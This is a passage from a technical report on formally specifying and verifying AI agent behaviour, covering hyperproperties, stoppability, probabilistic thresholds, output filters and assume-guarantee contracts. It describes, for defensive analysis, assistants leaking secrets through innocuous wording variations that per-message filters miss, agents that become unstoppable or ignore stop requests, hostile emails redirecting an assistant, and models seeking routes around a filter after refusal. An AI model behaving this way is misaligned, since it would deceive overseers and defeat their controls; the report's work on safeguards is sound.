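The message rule stands in for something the office cares about more, which is that outsiders learn nothing about its private files. Clarkson and Schneider use nearly the same rule, no writing to the network after reading a file, as an example of a policy that applies to each run separately. Secrecy, however, depends on how runs compare with each other. Suppose an assistant reads the salary file and then confirms a meeting with "Thursday works" if the salary is above £50,000 and "Thursday is fine" if it isn't. Neither email looks suspicious, and the leak appears only when someone compares runs with different salaries.

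A hyperproperty is a requirement on an agent's whole set of trajectories. Formally, it is the set of trajectory *sets* it allows, and an agent with trajectory set T satisfies a hyperproperty H when T ∈ H. Every constraint C, which is a set of trajectories, is equivalent to the hyperproperty made up of all subsets of C.

Clarkson and Schneider give a small example of how secrecy can fail when a system's choices are narrowed. A system holds a secret bit and chooses freely between outputting 0, outputting 1, and outputting the secret. The policy is that the *possible* outputs must not depend on the secret. A narrower system that always outputs the secret violates this policy.

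| System | Possible outputs if the secret is 0 | Possible outputs if the secret is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs 0, 1 or the secret | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Always outputs the secret | 0 | 1 |

If we write each trajectory as a pair (secret, output), the wider system has the trajectories (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). Someone who sees a 1 can't rule out either value of the secret, so the system satisfies the policy. The narrower system has only (0,0) and (1,1). Both of these were possible before, but now the output reveals the secret completely. (The policy ignores likelihood. If the wider system picks each action a third of the time, its output matches the secret in two cases out of three.)

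The example also proves that no ordinary constraint can express the policy. Suppose some constraint C did. The wider system satisfies the policy, so all four of its trajectories would be in C. The narrower system's two trajectories are among those four, so the narrower system would also satisfy C, even though it violates the policy.

Something similar could happen with a language model. Models usually choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At ordinary settings, nearly any wording of the Thursday email is possible whatever the salary file contains, so the assistant may well satisfy the policy on possible outputs. If an engineer sets the temperature to zero to make the emails more predictable, the model always picks the most likely word. If the most likely wording depends on the salary, the email now reveals it, even though the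 engineer has only removed possible runs. I think that for most offices the policy was too weak to begin with, since the salary was already affecting how likely each wording was.

Every hyperproperty therefore has the weaker kind of independence, because its verdict depends only on the trajectory set T, so two agents with the same T get the same verdict. Whether the verdict stays the same when T is narrowed depends on the hyperproperty.

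### Which hyperproperties survive narrowing?

Clarkson and Schneider show that refinement works for exactly those hyperproperties that are subset-closed. A hyperproperty H is subset-closed if, whenever it allows a set of trajectories, it also allows every subset of that set. This result nearly restates the requirement, but it gives a test for particular definitions of secrecy.

Finkbeiner (2023), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, surveys a notation called HyperLTL that makes the test easier. It adds two quantifiers to linear temporal logic, ∀π for "every trajectory π" and ∃π for "some trajectory π". Observational determinism, a strict form of secrecy, then looks like this:

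∀π ∀π′ (l_π ↔ l_π′) → G(o_π ↔ o_π′)

Here l is the public input and o is what an outsider can see. If two trajectories start with the same public input, they must look the same to the outsider at every step, whatever the private files contain. Removing trajectories can't create a mismatch between those that remain, so this hyperproperty is subset-closed.

Generalized noninterference is more lenient:

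∀π ∀π′ ∃π″ G((h_π ↔ h_π″) ∧ (l_π′ ↔ l_π″) ∧ (o_π′ ↔ o_π″))

One hyperproperty requires that, for any trajectories π and π′, the agent also has a trajectory π″ that combines the private input of π with the public input and output of π′. An outsider who sees the public side of π′ can then never rule out the private input of π. Narrowing, which replaces the agent with one that has only some of its trajectories, may remove π″ but keep π and π′, and the hyperproperty then fails. In general, a formula that uses only ∀ still holds after narrowing, but one that uses ∃ may not, because it can depend on a trajectory that the replacement lacks. An upper limit on the average response time over all runs can fail for a similar reason, since the replacement may lack the fast runs.

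Clarkson and Schneider also extend the idea of a safety constraint to hyperproperties. A hyperproperty is a safety hyperproperty if every violation shows in finitely many finite beginnings of runs and cannot be repaired by continuing those runs or adding others. All safety hyperproperties are subset-closed, so if a wider agent satisfies one, a narrower agent does too. Any beginnings that show a violation by the narrower agent also belong to runs of the wider agent, which would therefore violate the same hyperproperty.

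Violations of some safety hyperproperties can be exposed only by comparing many runs. In one of Clarkson and Schneider's examples, a system splits a secret into k shares, all of which are needed to recover it, and the system must never output all k shares across its possible runs. If an assistant reveals one share per session, the violation could go undetected in any k − 1 sessions. Observational determinism needs only two runs, so two copies of the assistant can be run side by side, with the same public inputs but different private files, and recorded as one system. The requirement that the copies never look different to an outsider is then an ordinary safety constraint on the combined system. This construction does not depend on how the assistant is built. Clarkson and Schneider prove that it also works with k copies whenever exposing a violation never takes more than k runs.

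Observational determinism is too strict for agents that act at random. It rejects the system that outputs 0, 1 or the secret, which seems right, but it also rejects a system that ignores the secret and tosses a coin. It would likewise reject the planner that breaks near-ties at random and a language model that varies its wording. One repair is to treat the random choices as part of the public input and compare only runs with the same choices. The coin-tossing system then passes, while the first system still fails because two runs in which it chooses "output the secret" show different outputs when the secrets differ. This works if the office can record or fix the random choices, as it could for its own planner but perhaps not for a vendor's network.

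Hyperproperties can concern more than secrets. Finkbeiner includes robustness, the guarantee that a disturbance won't move a system far from its expected trajectory. For example, an office might require that a misspelt word in a request never changes which files the assistant opens. This requirement also compares two runs and uses only ∀.

### Can the agent still stop?

Some requirements concern what an agent *could* do at a given moment. For example, the office might want stopping to remain possible at every point of a run. Here are two simple agents that can work or stop at each step and do nothing after stopping.

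The plain agent has one working state, from which it can always either work again or stop. The committing agent starts in a state that also allows both, but each time it works it may move into a second state, "committed", where it can only keep working. This move is not recorded. Both agents can work any number of times and then stop, or work forever, so their trajectory sets are identical. But only the committing agent can reach a state from which it can never stop.

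Computation tree logic, or CTL, expresses the difference by treating the future as a tree of possible continuations instead of a single line. It puts A, "on every path", or E, "on at least one path", in front of the operators of linear temporal logic. The office's condition is:

AG EF stopped

One condition is that, at every point on every path, at least one continuation leads to a stop. The plain agent satisfies this condition, but the committing agent doesn't, because no continuation from its committed state leads to a stop. Since the two agents have the same trajectory set, no constraint on this record and no hyperproperty can distinguish them.

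The hyperproperty "Every beginning of a run in T has some continuation in T that stops" comes close, and both agents satisfy it. It requires only that stopping always remain possible, whatever the record so far. It is not subset-closed either, because an agent that always works forever fails the requirement even though its trajectories are a subset of the plain agent's.

Computer scientists disagree about when two systems should count as behaving the same. Trace equivalence requires only that they have the same trajectories. Bisimulation requires more, and can be pictured as a game. The first player makes a move with either agent, and the second player must make a move with the same label using the other agent. The agents are bisimilar if the second player can always do so. In our example, the first player has the committing agent work and enter its committed state, and the second player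 must answer by having the plain agent work. The first player then has the plain agent stop. The committing agent has no matching move, so the two agents are not bisimilar.

Rob van Glabbeek compared notions of equivalence between systems in *The Linear Time -- Branching Time Spectrum I*. He found fifteen that differ even for systems that do one thing at a time, have no hidden steps and have finitely many options at each step. Trace equivalence draws the fewest distinctions and bisimulation the most. He motivated several of these equivalences by imagining what someone could find out by pressing buttons on a machine.

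To tell apart some of the systems that bisimulation separates, a tester would have to copy a system in the middle of a run and explore every way it might continue. A common objection is that no realistic tester could do this, but copying is more feasible for software than for most machines. Someone who runs the committing agent could save its state after three tasks and restart it a hundred times. If none of the copies ever stops, that suggests, but doesn't prove, that the agent can no longer stop. A customer who can reach the agent only through a vendor's website can't run this test.

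Clarkson and Schneider reply differently to the argument that definitions based on bisimulation can express more than definitions based on traces. They answer that this holds only if the record contains too little information. If each entry contains the system's state as well as its action, the committing agent's record shows the move into "committed", and the two trajectory sets differ. The condition "stopping stays possible" then becomes a hyperproperty of the richer record, which requires that for every state that appears in any run, some run passes through that state and later stops.

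The reply is correct, but it creates a problem for an office that wants one rule for every assistant. Unlike the flag in the message rule, the committed state is an internal variable that nobody can work out from the agent's actions. This problem would not arise if every sequence of recorded events led to exactly one internal state. Two agents with the same trajectories would then also be bisimilar, because after any shared history each could do next whatever the other could. The script probably meets this condition if the record includes everything it reads. A language model that chooses words at random also meets it if its state is only the text so far and the record includes all of that text, but many assistants keep notes or reasoning that the record leaves out.

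*Proving Possibility Properties* (Lamport, 1998) gives a method for proving "always possibly" properties of specifications written in a linear-time logic. In the paper, Lamport asks what use there is in knowing that a user may press q and that a q may then appear on the screen. His commentary on the paper answers that such proofs are a sanity check on the specification. For example, a mathematical model of a cash machine and its user would be wrong if it made pressing a button impossible.

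For an agent that must not become unstoppable, the office usually wants something stronger than a possibility. It wants the agent to stop *when someone asks*. That is an ordinary constraint:

G(stop requested → F stopped)

Suppose both agents now stop only on request, and the committing agent ignores requests once it is in the committed state. Its trajectory set then contains the run "work, stop requested, work, work, …", which the plain agent's set does not. Telling the agents apart previously required a tree of futures, but now a single run is enough, provided that someone in the environment asks the agent to stop. That run must be infinite unless the office adds a deadline.

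### The same assistant in a different office

A trajectory set depends on both the agent and its environment. Suppose a network-based assistant works in an office where it receives email only from colleagues, and it never sends anything after reading private data. In a second office, the same assistant, with the same weights, receives email from anyone, and it follows instructions in a hostile email to forward a file. It therefore satisfies the message rule only in the first office. Kupferman and Vardi, in *Module Checking Revisited*, state the general principle that an open system, meaning one that interacts with an environment, behaves differently in each environment and should meet its requirement in all of them.

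The inclusion argument shows that the second assistant can safely replace the first only if T₂ ⊆ T₁ in every environment where the office plans to use them. Testing in one office isn't enough, because the two assistants may have identical trajectory sets there only because nobody sends hostile mail or asks them to stop. Russell and Norvig's textbook describes a table that lists an action for every sequence of observations. Comparing these tables would settle the question for agents that don't act at random, since two such agents with the same table behave the same in every environment.

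To show that an agent satisfies an ordinary constraint in every environment, it is enough to check the most permissive one, in which any email may arrive and any tool may return anything at any time. Every other environment allows only some of these events, so the agent's trajectory set there is a subset of its set in the most permissive one. By the inclusion argument, a constraint that holds for the larger set also holds for the subset. Kupferman, Vardi and Wolper (2001) prove in *Module checking* that, for linear-time requirements, checking an open system against all environments coincides with ordinary model checking, in which a program searches all the runs of a model for a violation.

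The shortcut does not work for branching conditions, because a restrictive environment can remove a continuation that the condition needs. One such condition is AG EF stopped, which requires that stopping always remain possible. If an agent stops only on request, this condition holds where a request may come at any time and fails where the stop button is broken. Kupferman and colleagues found that checking CTL conditions against every environment is much harder than checking them against one. The problem is EXPTIME-complete, so the time needed can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. "Always possibly" conditions such as AG EF stopped are an exception, because existing tools either handle them correctly for open systems or need only easy adjustments.

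Passing in the most permissive environment is often too much to ask. No assistant can promise to answer every request if the file server may never respond. So a constraint that is meant to travel between offices should state what it assumes about the environment, as ContrAgent's contracts do:

G(query → F reply) → G(request → F answer)

If the file server eventually replies to every query, the assistant eventually answers every request. An office considering the assistant can check whether its server meets this condition.

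Such formulas have a loophole, because an if-then statement is true whenever its first half, the assumption, is false. An assistant could flood the server with queries until the server crashes, and the formula would then no longer require the assistant to answer anybody. The assumption should therefore concern things the agent can't influence, or the office should add a limit on queries.

The claim that a particular network obeys the message rule depends on an assumption about the environment, although the rule itself does not. "This assistant never sends after a private read" might apply in any environment, in an office that screens its incoming mail, or only in the office where someone tested the assistant. A buyer who moves the assistant to a new office needs to know which of these guarantees the vendor is offering.

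### An envelope for whole applications

Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, propose to build software around constraints of this type. They consider applications in which language-model agents carry out the core logic and may even change the application's structure as it runs. Each application comes with a specification S, which defines a "behavioral envelope":

E_S = {τ ∈ 𝒯 : Permitted_S(τ) = 1}

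𝒯 is the set of all conceivable trajectories of the application, and the envelope contains those that S permits. The specification prescribes no runtime (the software that executes the application), programming language or agent framework. In this report's terms, the envelope is an ordinary constraint, so the inclusion argument applies to it. Two implementations with the same trajectories get the same verdict, and if an implementation stays within the envelope, so does any other that produces only a subset of its trajectories.

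How neutral the envelope is in practice depends on what Permitted_S restricts. Rules about which tools an agent may use, or which actions need human approval, can apply to any agent, however it is built. But the trajectories also record the application's internal graph of agents, tools and data sources, and the envelope can limit the number of sub-agents, the depth of delegation, and the number of calls to a language model. A script that never calls a language model trivially satisfies the limit on calls, and a single large model that does all the work itself satisfies any limit on sub-agents. These limits help control costs and permissions, but they constrain how an application is organised more than what it does to the outside world.

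An envelope is a set of trajectories, so it can't express secrecy in the sense of the secret-bit example. Luo and Leon-Garcia discuss secrecy in a supply-chain example, where a purchasing agent needs to know the company's stock levels to negotiate but mustn't reveal them, even indirectly, to a supplier. They propose inspecting outgoing messages and blocking or editing the revealing ones. That can catch a message that mentions a shortage, but it would miss an agent whose polite phrases vary with the stock level, because each message is acceptable by itself.

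The proposal also has to get the agents to stay inside the envelope. A component called the agent mesh checks interactions as they happen and allows, blocks, edits or refers them to a human. Luo and Leon-Garcia write that the trajectories which actually occur will lie in the overlap between what the unconstrained agents might do and what the envelope permits. This is slightly too tidy, for the same reason that adding a filter isn't always a narrowing. An agent that receives a refusal may do something that it would never have done without one. The resulting trajectory can still lie inside the envelope, but it needn't be one that the unconstrained agents could have produced. (They present the formula as a characterisation and not as a complete formal semantics.)

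They state their main assumption, that all policy-relevant access to tools, data, other agents and outside services passes through the mesh. If an agent has another route to the internet, the mesh can't keep the application inside its envelope. The specification is therefore portable only to runtimes that close off the other routes.

Luo and Leon-Garcia built a prototype and ran three applications on it: a research assistant, an emergency-response system and the supply chain. Claude Haiku 4.5 powered the agents. In 25 runs of each application, they showed every agent all the tools but left its permissions unchanged. The agents proposed 56, 45 and 86 forbidden actions respectively, and the mesh blocked them all. For two of the applications, 25 runs also produced 25 different trajectories, which is a good reason to specify a permitted set instead of a fixed sequence.

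The prototype shows that a runtime can read such a specification and enforce parts of it, but Luo and Leon-Garcia describe the counts as "not a performance or security evaluation". They also don't test portability, which would require running the same specification on independently built runtimes and comparing the verdicts. This would be easy for spending limits and tool permissions, but harder for a rule such as "no message may disclose sensitive intent", which they list among their open questions because checking it may take a language model's judgement. Runtimes that use different models as judges may reach different verdicts on the same message, in which case the same specification defines a different envelope on each runtime.

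## How does one constraint apply to probabilistic and hybrid agents?

An agent that acts partly at random has a probability distribution over trajectories as well as a set of possible ones. Two planners might both email a salary figure to an outsider, one in every third run and the other once in a century. They could have the same set of possible trajectories, but an office would not consider them equally safe. For such agents, "never" in the message rule can mean several things, so an agent may satisfy the rule in one sense and break it in another.

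### Four readings of "never"

In this table, T is the agent's trajectory set, C is the set of permitted trajectories, P is probability, and E is the expected value, or the average over many runs.

| Reading | Condition | The message rule, read this way |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | T ⊆ C | No run with a send after a private read is possible |
| Almost sure | P(C) = 1 | Such runs have probability zero |
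| Threshold | P(not C) ≤ p | At most one run in 10,000 breaks the rule (p = 0.0001) |
| Budget | E[cost] ≤ B | On average, at most 0.0001 private files leave per run |

An event can be possible and still have probability zero. Suppose the mail server fails half the time, independently on each attempt, and the assistant retries until its message goes through. Every attempt could fail, but the chance of n failures in a row is (1/2)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows. The assistant therefore violates "every message eventually goes through" on the strict reading but satisfies it almost surely. The almost-sure reading is usually more sensible for liveness constraints, because an assistant shouldn't be faulted for a failure that has probability zero.

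The two readings of the message rule are equivalent as long as the agent and its environment have finitely many options at each step. A violation always shows in some finite beginning of the run. If that beginning is possible, it results from finitely many random choices, each with a probability above zero, so the product of those probabilities is also above zero.

The threshold and the budget both allow some violations, but the threshold limits the probability that a run breaks the rule, while the budget limits the expected cost per run. Suppose assistant A emails out one private file in 1% of runs, and assistant B emails out 10,000 files in 0.01% of runs. A breaks the rule a hundred times as often, but B leaks a hundred times as many files, an average of one per run against A's 0.01. A threshold of 0.1% therefore admits only B, and a budget of 0.1 files per run admits only A. Geibel, who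 works on reinforcement learning, treats capping the expected cost and capping the probability that a single run's cost exceeds a set limit as separate control problems. If every forbidden run costs at least 1, though, a budget also implies a threshold, because the probability of a forbidden run can't exceed the expected cost.

### Small probabilities in neural networks

Networks that choose words or actions usually end in a softmax, a function that turns scores into probabilities. If the network gives option i the score zᵢ, the probability of choosing it is

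pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The exponential of any finite number is positive, so every option gets some probability, even if an option that scores 20 points below the favourite is only about two billionths as likely. A language model writes a tool call as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the probability of the whole call is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which is also positive. So after any private read, some continuation with positive probability contains a send. A network that samples this way fails the strict and almost-sure readings of the message rule however well its developers trained it, because training can lower a score only by a finite amount.

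In practice, some probabilities do become exactly zero. Computers round very small numbers to zero, and many systems sample only from the most likely tokens or always take the most likely one. But which tokens remain depends on the network's scores, so a forbidden send is excluded only in runs where the network already gave it a low score.

Masking excludes a forbidden action in every run by setting its score to minus infinity before the softmax. Since exp(−∞) = 0, the action's probability is zero. Xiao and colleagues mention an earlier system, Safety Chip, which compiles temporal-logic formulas into masks that block robots' unsafe actions. A mask for the message rule needs the flag that records whether a private read has happened, and it must cover every way of expressing a send. If it meets both requirements, the network and mask together satisfy the strict reading, though the network alone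 doesn't.

Masking an action can also do harm, because the probabilities of the remaining actions grow so that they still add up to 1. Suppose that after a private read the assistant asks the user for permission half the time and sends without permission 1% of the time. If an engineer masks the permission request because users find it annoying, the probability of sending without permission rises to 2%. Removing possible runs can never turn a pass into a fail under an ordinary constraint, but here an assistant that met a 1.5% threshold for violations now misses it.

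Run length matters as well. If the chance of a forbidden send at each step after the read is ε, the chance of at least one in n steps is

1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in a million, a run of a thousand further steps has a 0.1% chance of breaking the rule, and a run of ten million steps will almost certainly break it. So a limit of "at most one run in 10,000" means little for an assistant that runs continuously, unless the office also specifies how long a run lasts.

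### Writing a threshold as a formula

Hansson and Jonsson published the standard notation for thresholds, probabilistic computation tree logic or PCTL, in 1994. It builds on CTL, where A means "on every path" and E means "on at least one path". Katoen, in *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems*, describes PCTL's probability operator as the counterpart of those two. The message rule with a threshold becomes

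P≤0.0001 [F violation]

Here "violation" labels the state the agent enters when it sends after a private read, and the formula means that the probability of ever entering that state is at most 0.0001. Katoen points out that such a formula is still either true or false, even though it contains a probability.

PCTL formulas describe Markov chains, which are systems that move between states with fixed probabilities, where the next move depends only on the current state. Suppose that once the assistant has read a private file, it sends a message at the next step with probability 0.002, finishes the run with probability 0.198, and otherwise does something harmless and stays where it is. Let x be the probability that it ever sends. It can do so at once, or it can stay put and face the same chances again:

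x = 0.002 + 0.8x

This gives x = 0.01, so in the "file read" state the formula is true with a threshold of 1% and false with a threshold of 0.01%.

The verdict depends on the state in which one evaluates the formula. If only half of all runs include a private read, the probability of a violation is 0.5% at the start of a run and 1% just after the read. It might be 50% just after a hostile email. An office worried about attackers would want its threshold to hold in every state the assistant can reach, because a limit that applies only at the start constrains the average over all runs, which can be low even if a few runs are dangerous.

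*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) applies PCTL to agents of any build, whether a language model, another neural network, a set of rules or a mixture picks the actions. It learns a Markov chain by counting transitions in recorded runs. In one example, a household agent in the kitchen with the stove off turned it on next in 31 of 184 recorded moves, so that transition gets a probability of 16.85%. A monitor then computes the chance of staying safe from the agent's present state and intervenes when the chance gets too low. The formula carries over from one agent to another, but the chain describes one agent's behavior, so a new chain must be learned when the agent changes. The chain also depends on a good choice of states. A language model responds to its whole conversation, so two runs in the state "file read" may carry very different risks if one of them contains a hostile email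 from an earlier step.

A violation rate also depends on the mix of tasks the agent is given. An assistant that broke the rule in 1% of last month's runs might break it in half its runs if an attacker learned which emails succeed and sent only those. Unlike the strict reading, thresholds and budgets require figures for how often hostile emails arrive.

### Spending a budget

A Markov decision process is a Markov chain in which the agent picks an action in each state, and the state and action together determine the probabilities of the next state. *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Altman, 1999) is the standard treatment of budgets. It describes a controller that minimises one expected cost while keeping the others under set limits. For example, an office might minimise the time spent on each request while keeping the expected number of leaked files under B.

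Such a limit can have odd results. Suppose the assistant can handle a request quickly, with a 1% chance of leaking one file, or carefully, with no chance of a leak. The budget is an average of 0.005 leaked files per run. Half of all days are quiet, and on those days the careful method has no downside. The best plan within the budget is to be careful on quiet days and quick on busy ones, which gives an average of exactly 0.005. On busy days, though, the assistant leaks at twice the budgeted rate, and the plan is acceptable only because the quiet days lower the average.

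If every day were busy, the best plan would be to toss a coin before each request, because randomness lets the assistant use up the budget exactly. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) explains that without constraints an agent can always do as well as possible by following a fixed rule from states to actions, while the constrained problem considers policies that use the whole history and act at random.

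Planning usually relies on Bellman's principle, that the rest of an optimal plan is itself optimal from the point the plan has reached. The busy-day plan violates this principle, because someone who planned afresh on a busy morning, with the same budget of 0.005, would use the quick method for only half the requests. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) proves that limits on expected frequencies can make the *only* optimal policy violate the principle, and that limits on each separate run don't.

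One way to limit each run is an almost-sure constraint, which *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) writes as

P[c₁ + c₂ + … + c_H ≤ B] = 1

where H is the number of steps and c₁ to c_H are the costs. An anytime constraint is stricter and requires the running total to stay within the budget at every step. If an assistant with £500 to spend pays an £800 deposit and later gets £400 back, it ends within budget but was over it in between. No refund exists for a leaked file, so for the message rule the two constraints agree.

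*Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) handles expected, almost-sure and anytime limits in one framework. For an expected limit, the future cost is averaged over the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. An almost-sure limit has to hold on every history with a probability above zero, however unlikely. A network with a softmax and no mask will usually fail an almost-sure limit, because the softmax gives every action, including those that break the limit, a probability above zero.

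### Averages within a run and across runs

A small change of wording can turn one kind of requirement into another. Clarkson and Schneider compare two sentences that might appear in a service agreement:

- The mean response time in each run is less than 1 second.
- The mean response time over all runs is less than 1 second.

Suppose an assistant answers one request per run, taking half a second in 99 runs out of 100 and 20 seconds in the other. The slow run violates the requirement on each run, but the average over all runs is 0.695 seconds, which meets the requirement on the overall mean.

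The requirement on each run is an ordinary constraint because one can judge each run by itself. A customer who waited 20 seconds can prove a violation with a single record. The requirement on the overall mean is a hyperproperty. Whether a 20-second wait is acceptable depends on how fast the other runs are, so no one can prove a violation from a single run. An almost-sure limit on leaked files differs from a limit on the expected number in the same way.

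Clarkson and Schneider's formula for the overall mean collects all the response times into a set and averages them. A set contains each value only once, so in the example above the formula, taken literally, averages 0.5 and 20 to get 10.25 seconds, which isn't the average in the usual sense. The trajectory set shows that a slow run can happen but not how often, and thresholds, budgets and ordinary means all depend on how often it does.

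Clarkson and Schneider show how to supply the missing information by encoding a probabilistic system as a set of trajectories whose states include the probabilities. Probability thresholds then become hyperproperties of that set. So probabilistic requirements keep the weaker kind of independence, in which two agents with the same distribution over trajectories get the same verdict, however they are built. But a vendor's customers can't see the probabilities inside its network, so they have to estimate them from runs.

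### Contracts between the parts of an agent

A hybrid agent has several parts, and usually no single method can examine them all. An engineer may be able to prove properties of a rule filter that nobody can prove of the language model beside it. Assume-guarantee contracts let the engineer reason about each part separately. Each contract specifies what a part guarantees if the parts around it keep their own guarantees.

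ContrAgent's contracts hold between an agent and its environment. Inside a hybrid agent, each part belongs to the environment of the others. A contract pairs an assumption A with a guarantee G, both sets of trajectories. A part satisfies the contract if each of its trajectories lies in G or outside A. Xiao and colleagues call a contract consistent if some part could satisfy it and compatible if some environment could meet its assumption. Compatibility is worth checking because a contract that assumes the mail server is both on and off has no possible environment, so every part satisfies it, whatever it guarantees.

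The hybrid office assistant needs two contracts to keep the message rule:

- The filter assumes that it sees every private read and every attempted send, correctly labelled. It guarantees that it approves no send after a private read.
- The software that carries out tool calls assumes nothing. It guarantees that it shows the filter every read and every attempted send, correctly labelled, and carries out only the sends that the filter approves.

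The tool software guarantees what the filter assumes, so together they imply the message rule. The proof doesn't depend on the language model, so one could swap in a different model or a planner without redoing it. The proof does require that all sending go through the tool software.

In a longer chain of components, each component's guarantee can serve as the next one's assumption. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a care robot told to visit rooms 12, 15 and 18 and bring water if needed. The first layer checks the language model's plan against the user's wishes and the home's policies. The second checks the plan against the state of the building, blocks the visit to room 15 because of a medical procedure, and sets a speed limit for a dim corridor. The third controls movement and guarantees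 that the robot hits nobody, assuming it is in an approved place and under the speed limit. Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single check could replace the three, because the information each one needs becomes available at a different time. This is a position paper with illustrative numbers, and nobody has yet built and measured the system.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) lists four conditions under which two agents that work in sequence can combine their contracts. The first agent's output has the right type to be the second's input. The first agent's guarantee, together with whatever must hold at the hand-off, implies the second's assumption. Nothing that the first agent may do is on the second's list of forbidden actions. If the first agent breaks a minor rule and recovers, it leaves things in a state that the second can accept. An agent that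 "recovered" from a badly formatted report by deleting it would fail this last condition, because the next agent would have nothing to work on.

*Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (2026) uses a stricter test for teams of learned agents. Each contract sets a minimum probability for each event it covers, and two contracts can combine only if they have no event in common. The language model and the filter would fail this test if both contracts covered the event "send". Splitting that event into "propose a send" for the model and "approve a send" for the filter removes the overlap and makes clear which component is responsible for each step.

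### When guarantees go in a circle

When each of two parts assumes what the other guarantees, both can satisfy their contracts while the whole system violates the constraint. Suppose an assistant consists of a drafter, which writes messages, and a checker, which edits them. Each guarantees that it never adds private text to a message, provided the other never does. If both add private text at the same step, each assumption is false, so both parts satisfy their contracts even though the private text leaves the office.

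The fix is to write the contracts step by step. For every step n, the drafter must add no private text at step n if the checker has added none before step n, and vice versa. Nothing happens before step 1, so if both meet their contracts, neither adds private text at step 1. Neither then adds any at step 2, and so on for every later step. Circular contracts of this kind are sound for safety constraints because every violation of a safety constraint first occurs at some particular step.

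Liveness constraints have no such step, so the repair doesn't work for them. Suppose the drafter eventually submits a draft if the checker eventually asks for one, and the checker eventually asks if the drafter eventually submits. Both can wait forever. Both assumptions are then false, so both contracts hold even though no email is sent. To prevent this, one part has to act without waiting for the other. For example, the drafter might guarantee a draft within ten steps of every request, whatever the checker does.

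### Parts that act in continuous time

The care robot's speed and position change continuously, so a list of events describes them poorly. Signal temporal logic is a version of temporal logic for quantities that vary over time. Its formulas compare a quantity with a number, and its operators carry time intervals. If an office robot carries confidential printouts, and d is its distance in metres from the nearest visitor, the formula

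G[0,600] (d ≥ 2)

means that the robot stays at least two metres from visitors for the next 600 seconds. Besides a yes or no, the logic gives a margin called the robustness degree. Here it is the smallest value of d − 2 during the interval. If the robot comes no closer than 2.3 metres, the margin is 0.3, and if it comes within 1.9 metres, the margin is −0.1 and the robot has broken the rule. In Bensalem and colleagues' design, the movement layer watches this margin and can step in before it reaches zero.

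Signal temporal logic can add a time limit to the message rule too, such as no sending for 24 hours after a private read. Wang and colleagues translate part of the logic into CTL to express traffic rules with deadlines. The margin is harder to apply to the message rule, because an assistant either sends an email or doesn't. Bensalem and colleagues would like contracts for language models to weaken gradually, rather than become void, when an assumption is slightly wrong, but they acknowledge that nobody yet has a suitable way to measure distance between the meanings that language models work with.

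### A filter that misses 2%

The proof for the hybrid assistant assumed that the filter always recognises a send. Real filters make mistakes, for instance because an invitation to an outside calendar carries a message that the filter doesn't look for. Suppose the language model tries to send after a private read in 1% of runs. Engineers test the filter separately by planting one forbidden send in each of many runs, and it misses 2% of them. If the model's errors and the filter's misses are independent, the rate of violations is

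0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002

or 0.02% of runs. In 10,000 runs the office should expect about two violations. If the runs are also independent of one another, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.0002)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.86

or 86%. So the assistant fails the strict reading of the message rule, meets a threshold of 0.1% per run, and will still probably break the rule this year if the office uses it 10,000 times.

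Multiplying the two rates is correct only if the errors are independent. Bhardwaj and colleagues give the exact formula for two safeguards that both have to fail:

P(both fail) = P(model errs) × P(filter misses) + covariance

The covariance is positive if the two failures tend to occur in the same runs, and negative if they tend to avoid each other. The violation rate for the assistant could lie anywhere between zero and 1%, even though the 1% and the 2% stay the same:

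| How the failures coincide | Violation rate | Expected violations in 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Never in the same run | 0% | 0 |
| Independently | 0.02% | 2 |
| With a correlation of 0.1 | 0.16% | 16 |
| The filter misses every attempt the model makes | 1% | 100 |

Even a correlation of 0.1, which most people would call weak, makes violations eight times as frequent. The office has reason to expect some correlation, because a cleverly written email may both get the model to send a file and direct it to a route the filter doesn't cover. A model may also look for such a route after being refused once.

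The correlation is likely to be worse if the filter is itself a language model, especially the same one. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested pairs of agents in which one handed its work to the other, over 18,000 tasks, with fixed scoring rules and a preregistered plan. When both agents ran the same Mistral model, both failed on 90% of the tasks on which either failed. Using a different model for the second agent reduced the association significantly, but choosing one from another vendor did not reduce it significantly further. The study is by three independent researchers and needs replication. Its failures were also common. In a related test with three workers, each copy of the model met its contract only about 61% of the time. Rare failures, such as the 1% here, might coincide less often or more often.

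Correlated failures are bad for safeguards that back each other up, but good for a chain in which every part has to work. The care robot is unsafe if any one of its three layers fails, so it is better for the failures to fall in the same few runs than to spread over many. Without any assumption about independence, Bensalem and colleagues' simplest bound is

P(safe) ≥ p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2

where p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the probabilities that the layers keep their guarantees. With three layers at 99% this gives at least 97%, almost the same as the 97.03% one gets by multiplying. The bound becomes useless for weaker parts. Bhardwaj and colleagues note that for four parts at 75% each, the corresponding bound is zero.

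For the filter, one can avoid assuming independence by measuring a different number:

P(violation) = P(model tries) × P(filter misses, given that the model tries)

This holds no matter how the failures coincide. But the second factor has to be estimated from the model's own attempts, which may be harder to catch than the ones engineers plant. If the model makes one attempt per hundred runs, collecting enough of them takes a while.

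Both factors depend on the combination of model and filter. Bensalem and colleagues point out that the structure of the contracts carries over when the underlying model is replaced, but the probabilities must be measured again. Suppose the office buys a better model that tries a forbidden send in only 0.1% of runs. If the remaining attempts are subtle and the filter misses half of them, the violation rate is 0.05%, two and a half times what the office calculated for the old model.

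## What can constraints on trajectories not express?

An office assistant that never comes across a private file conforms to the message rule, because all its trajectories are permitted, but it doesn't follow the rule, because the rule plays no part in what it does. Kant's example of this difference was a shopkeeper who gives every customer the right change because a reputation for honesty is good for business. His till records look the same as those of a shopkeeper who gives the right change because the customers are owed it.

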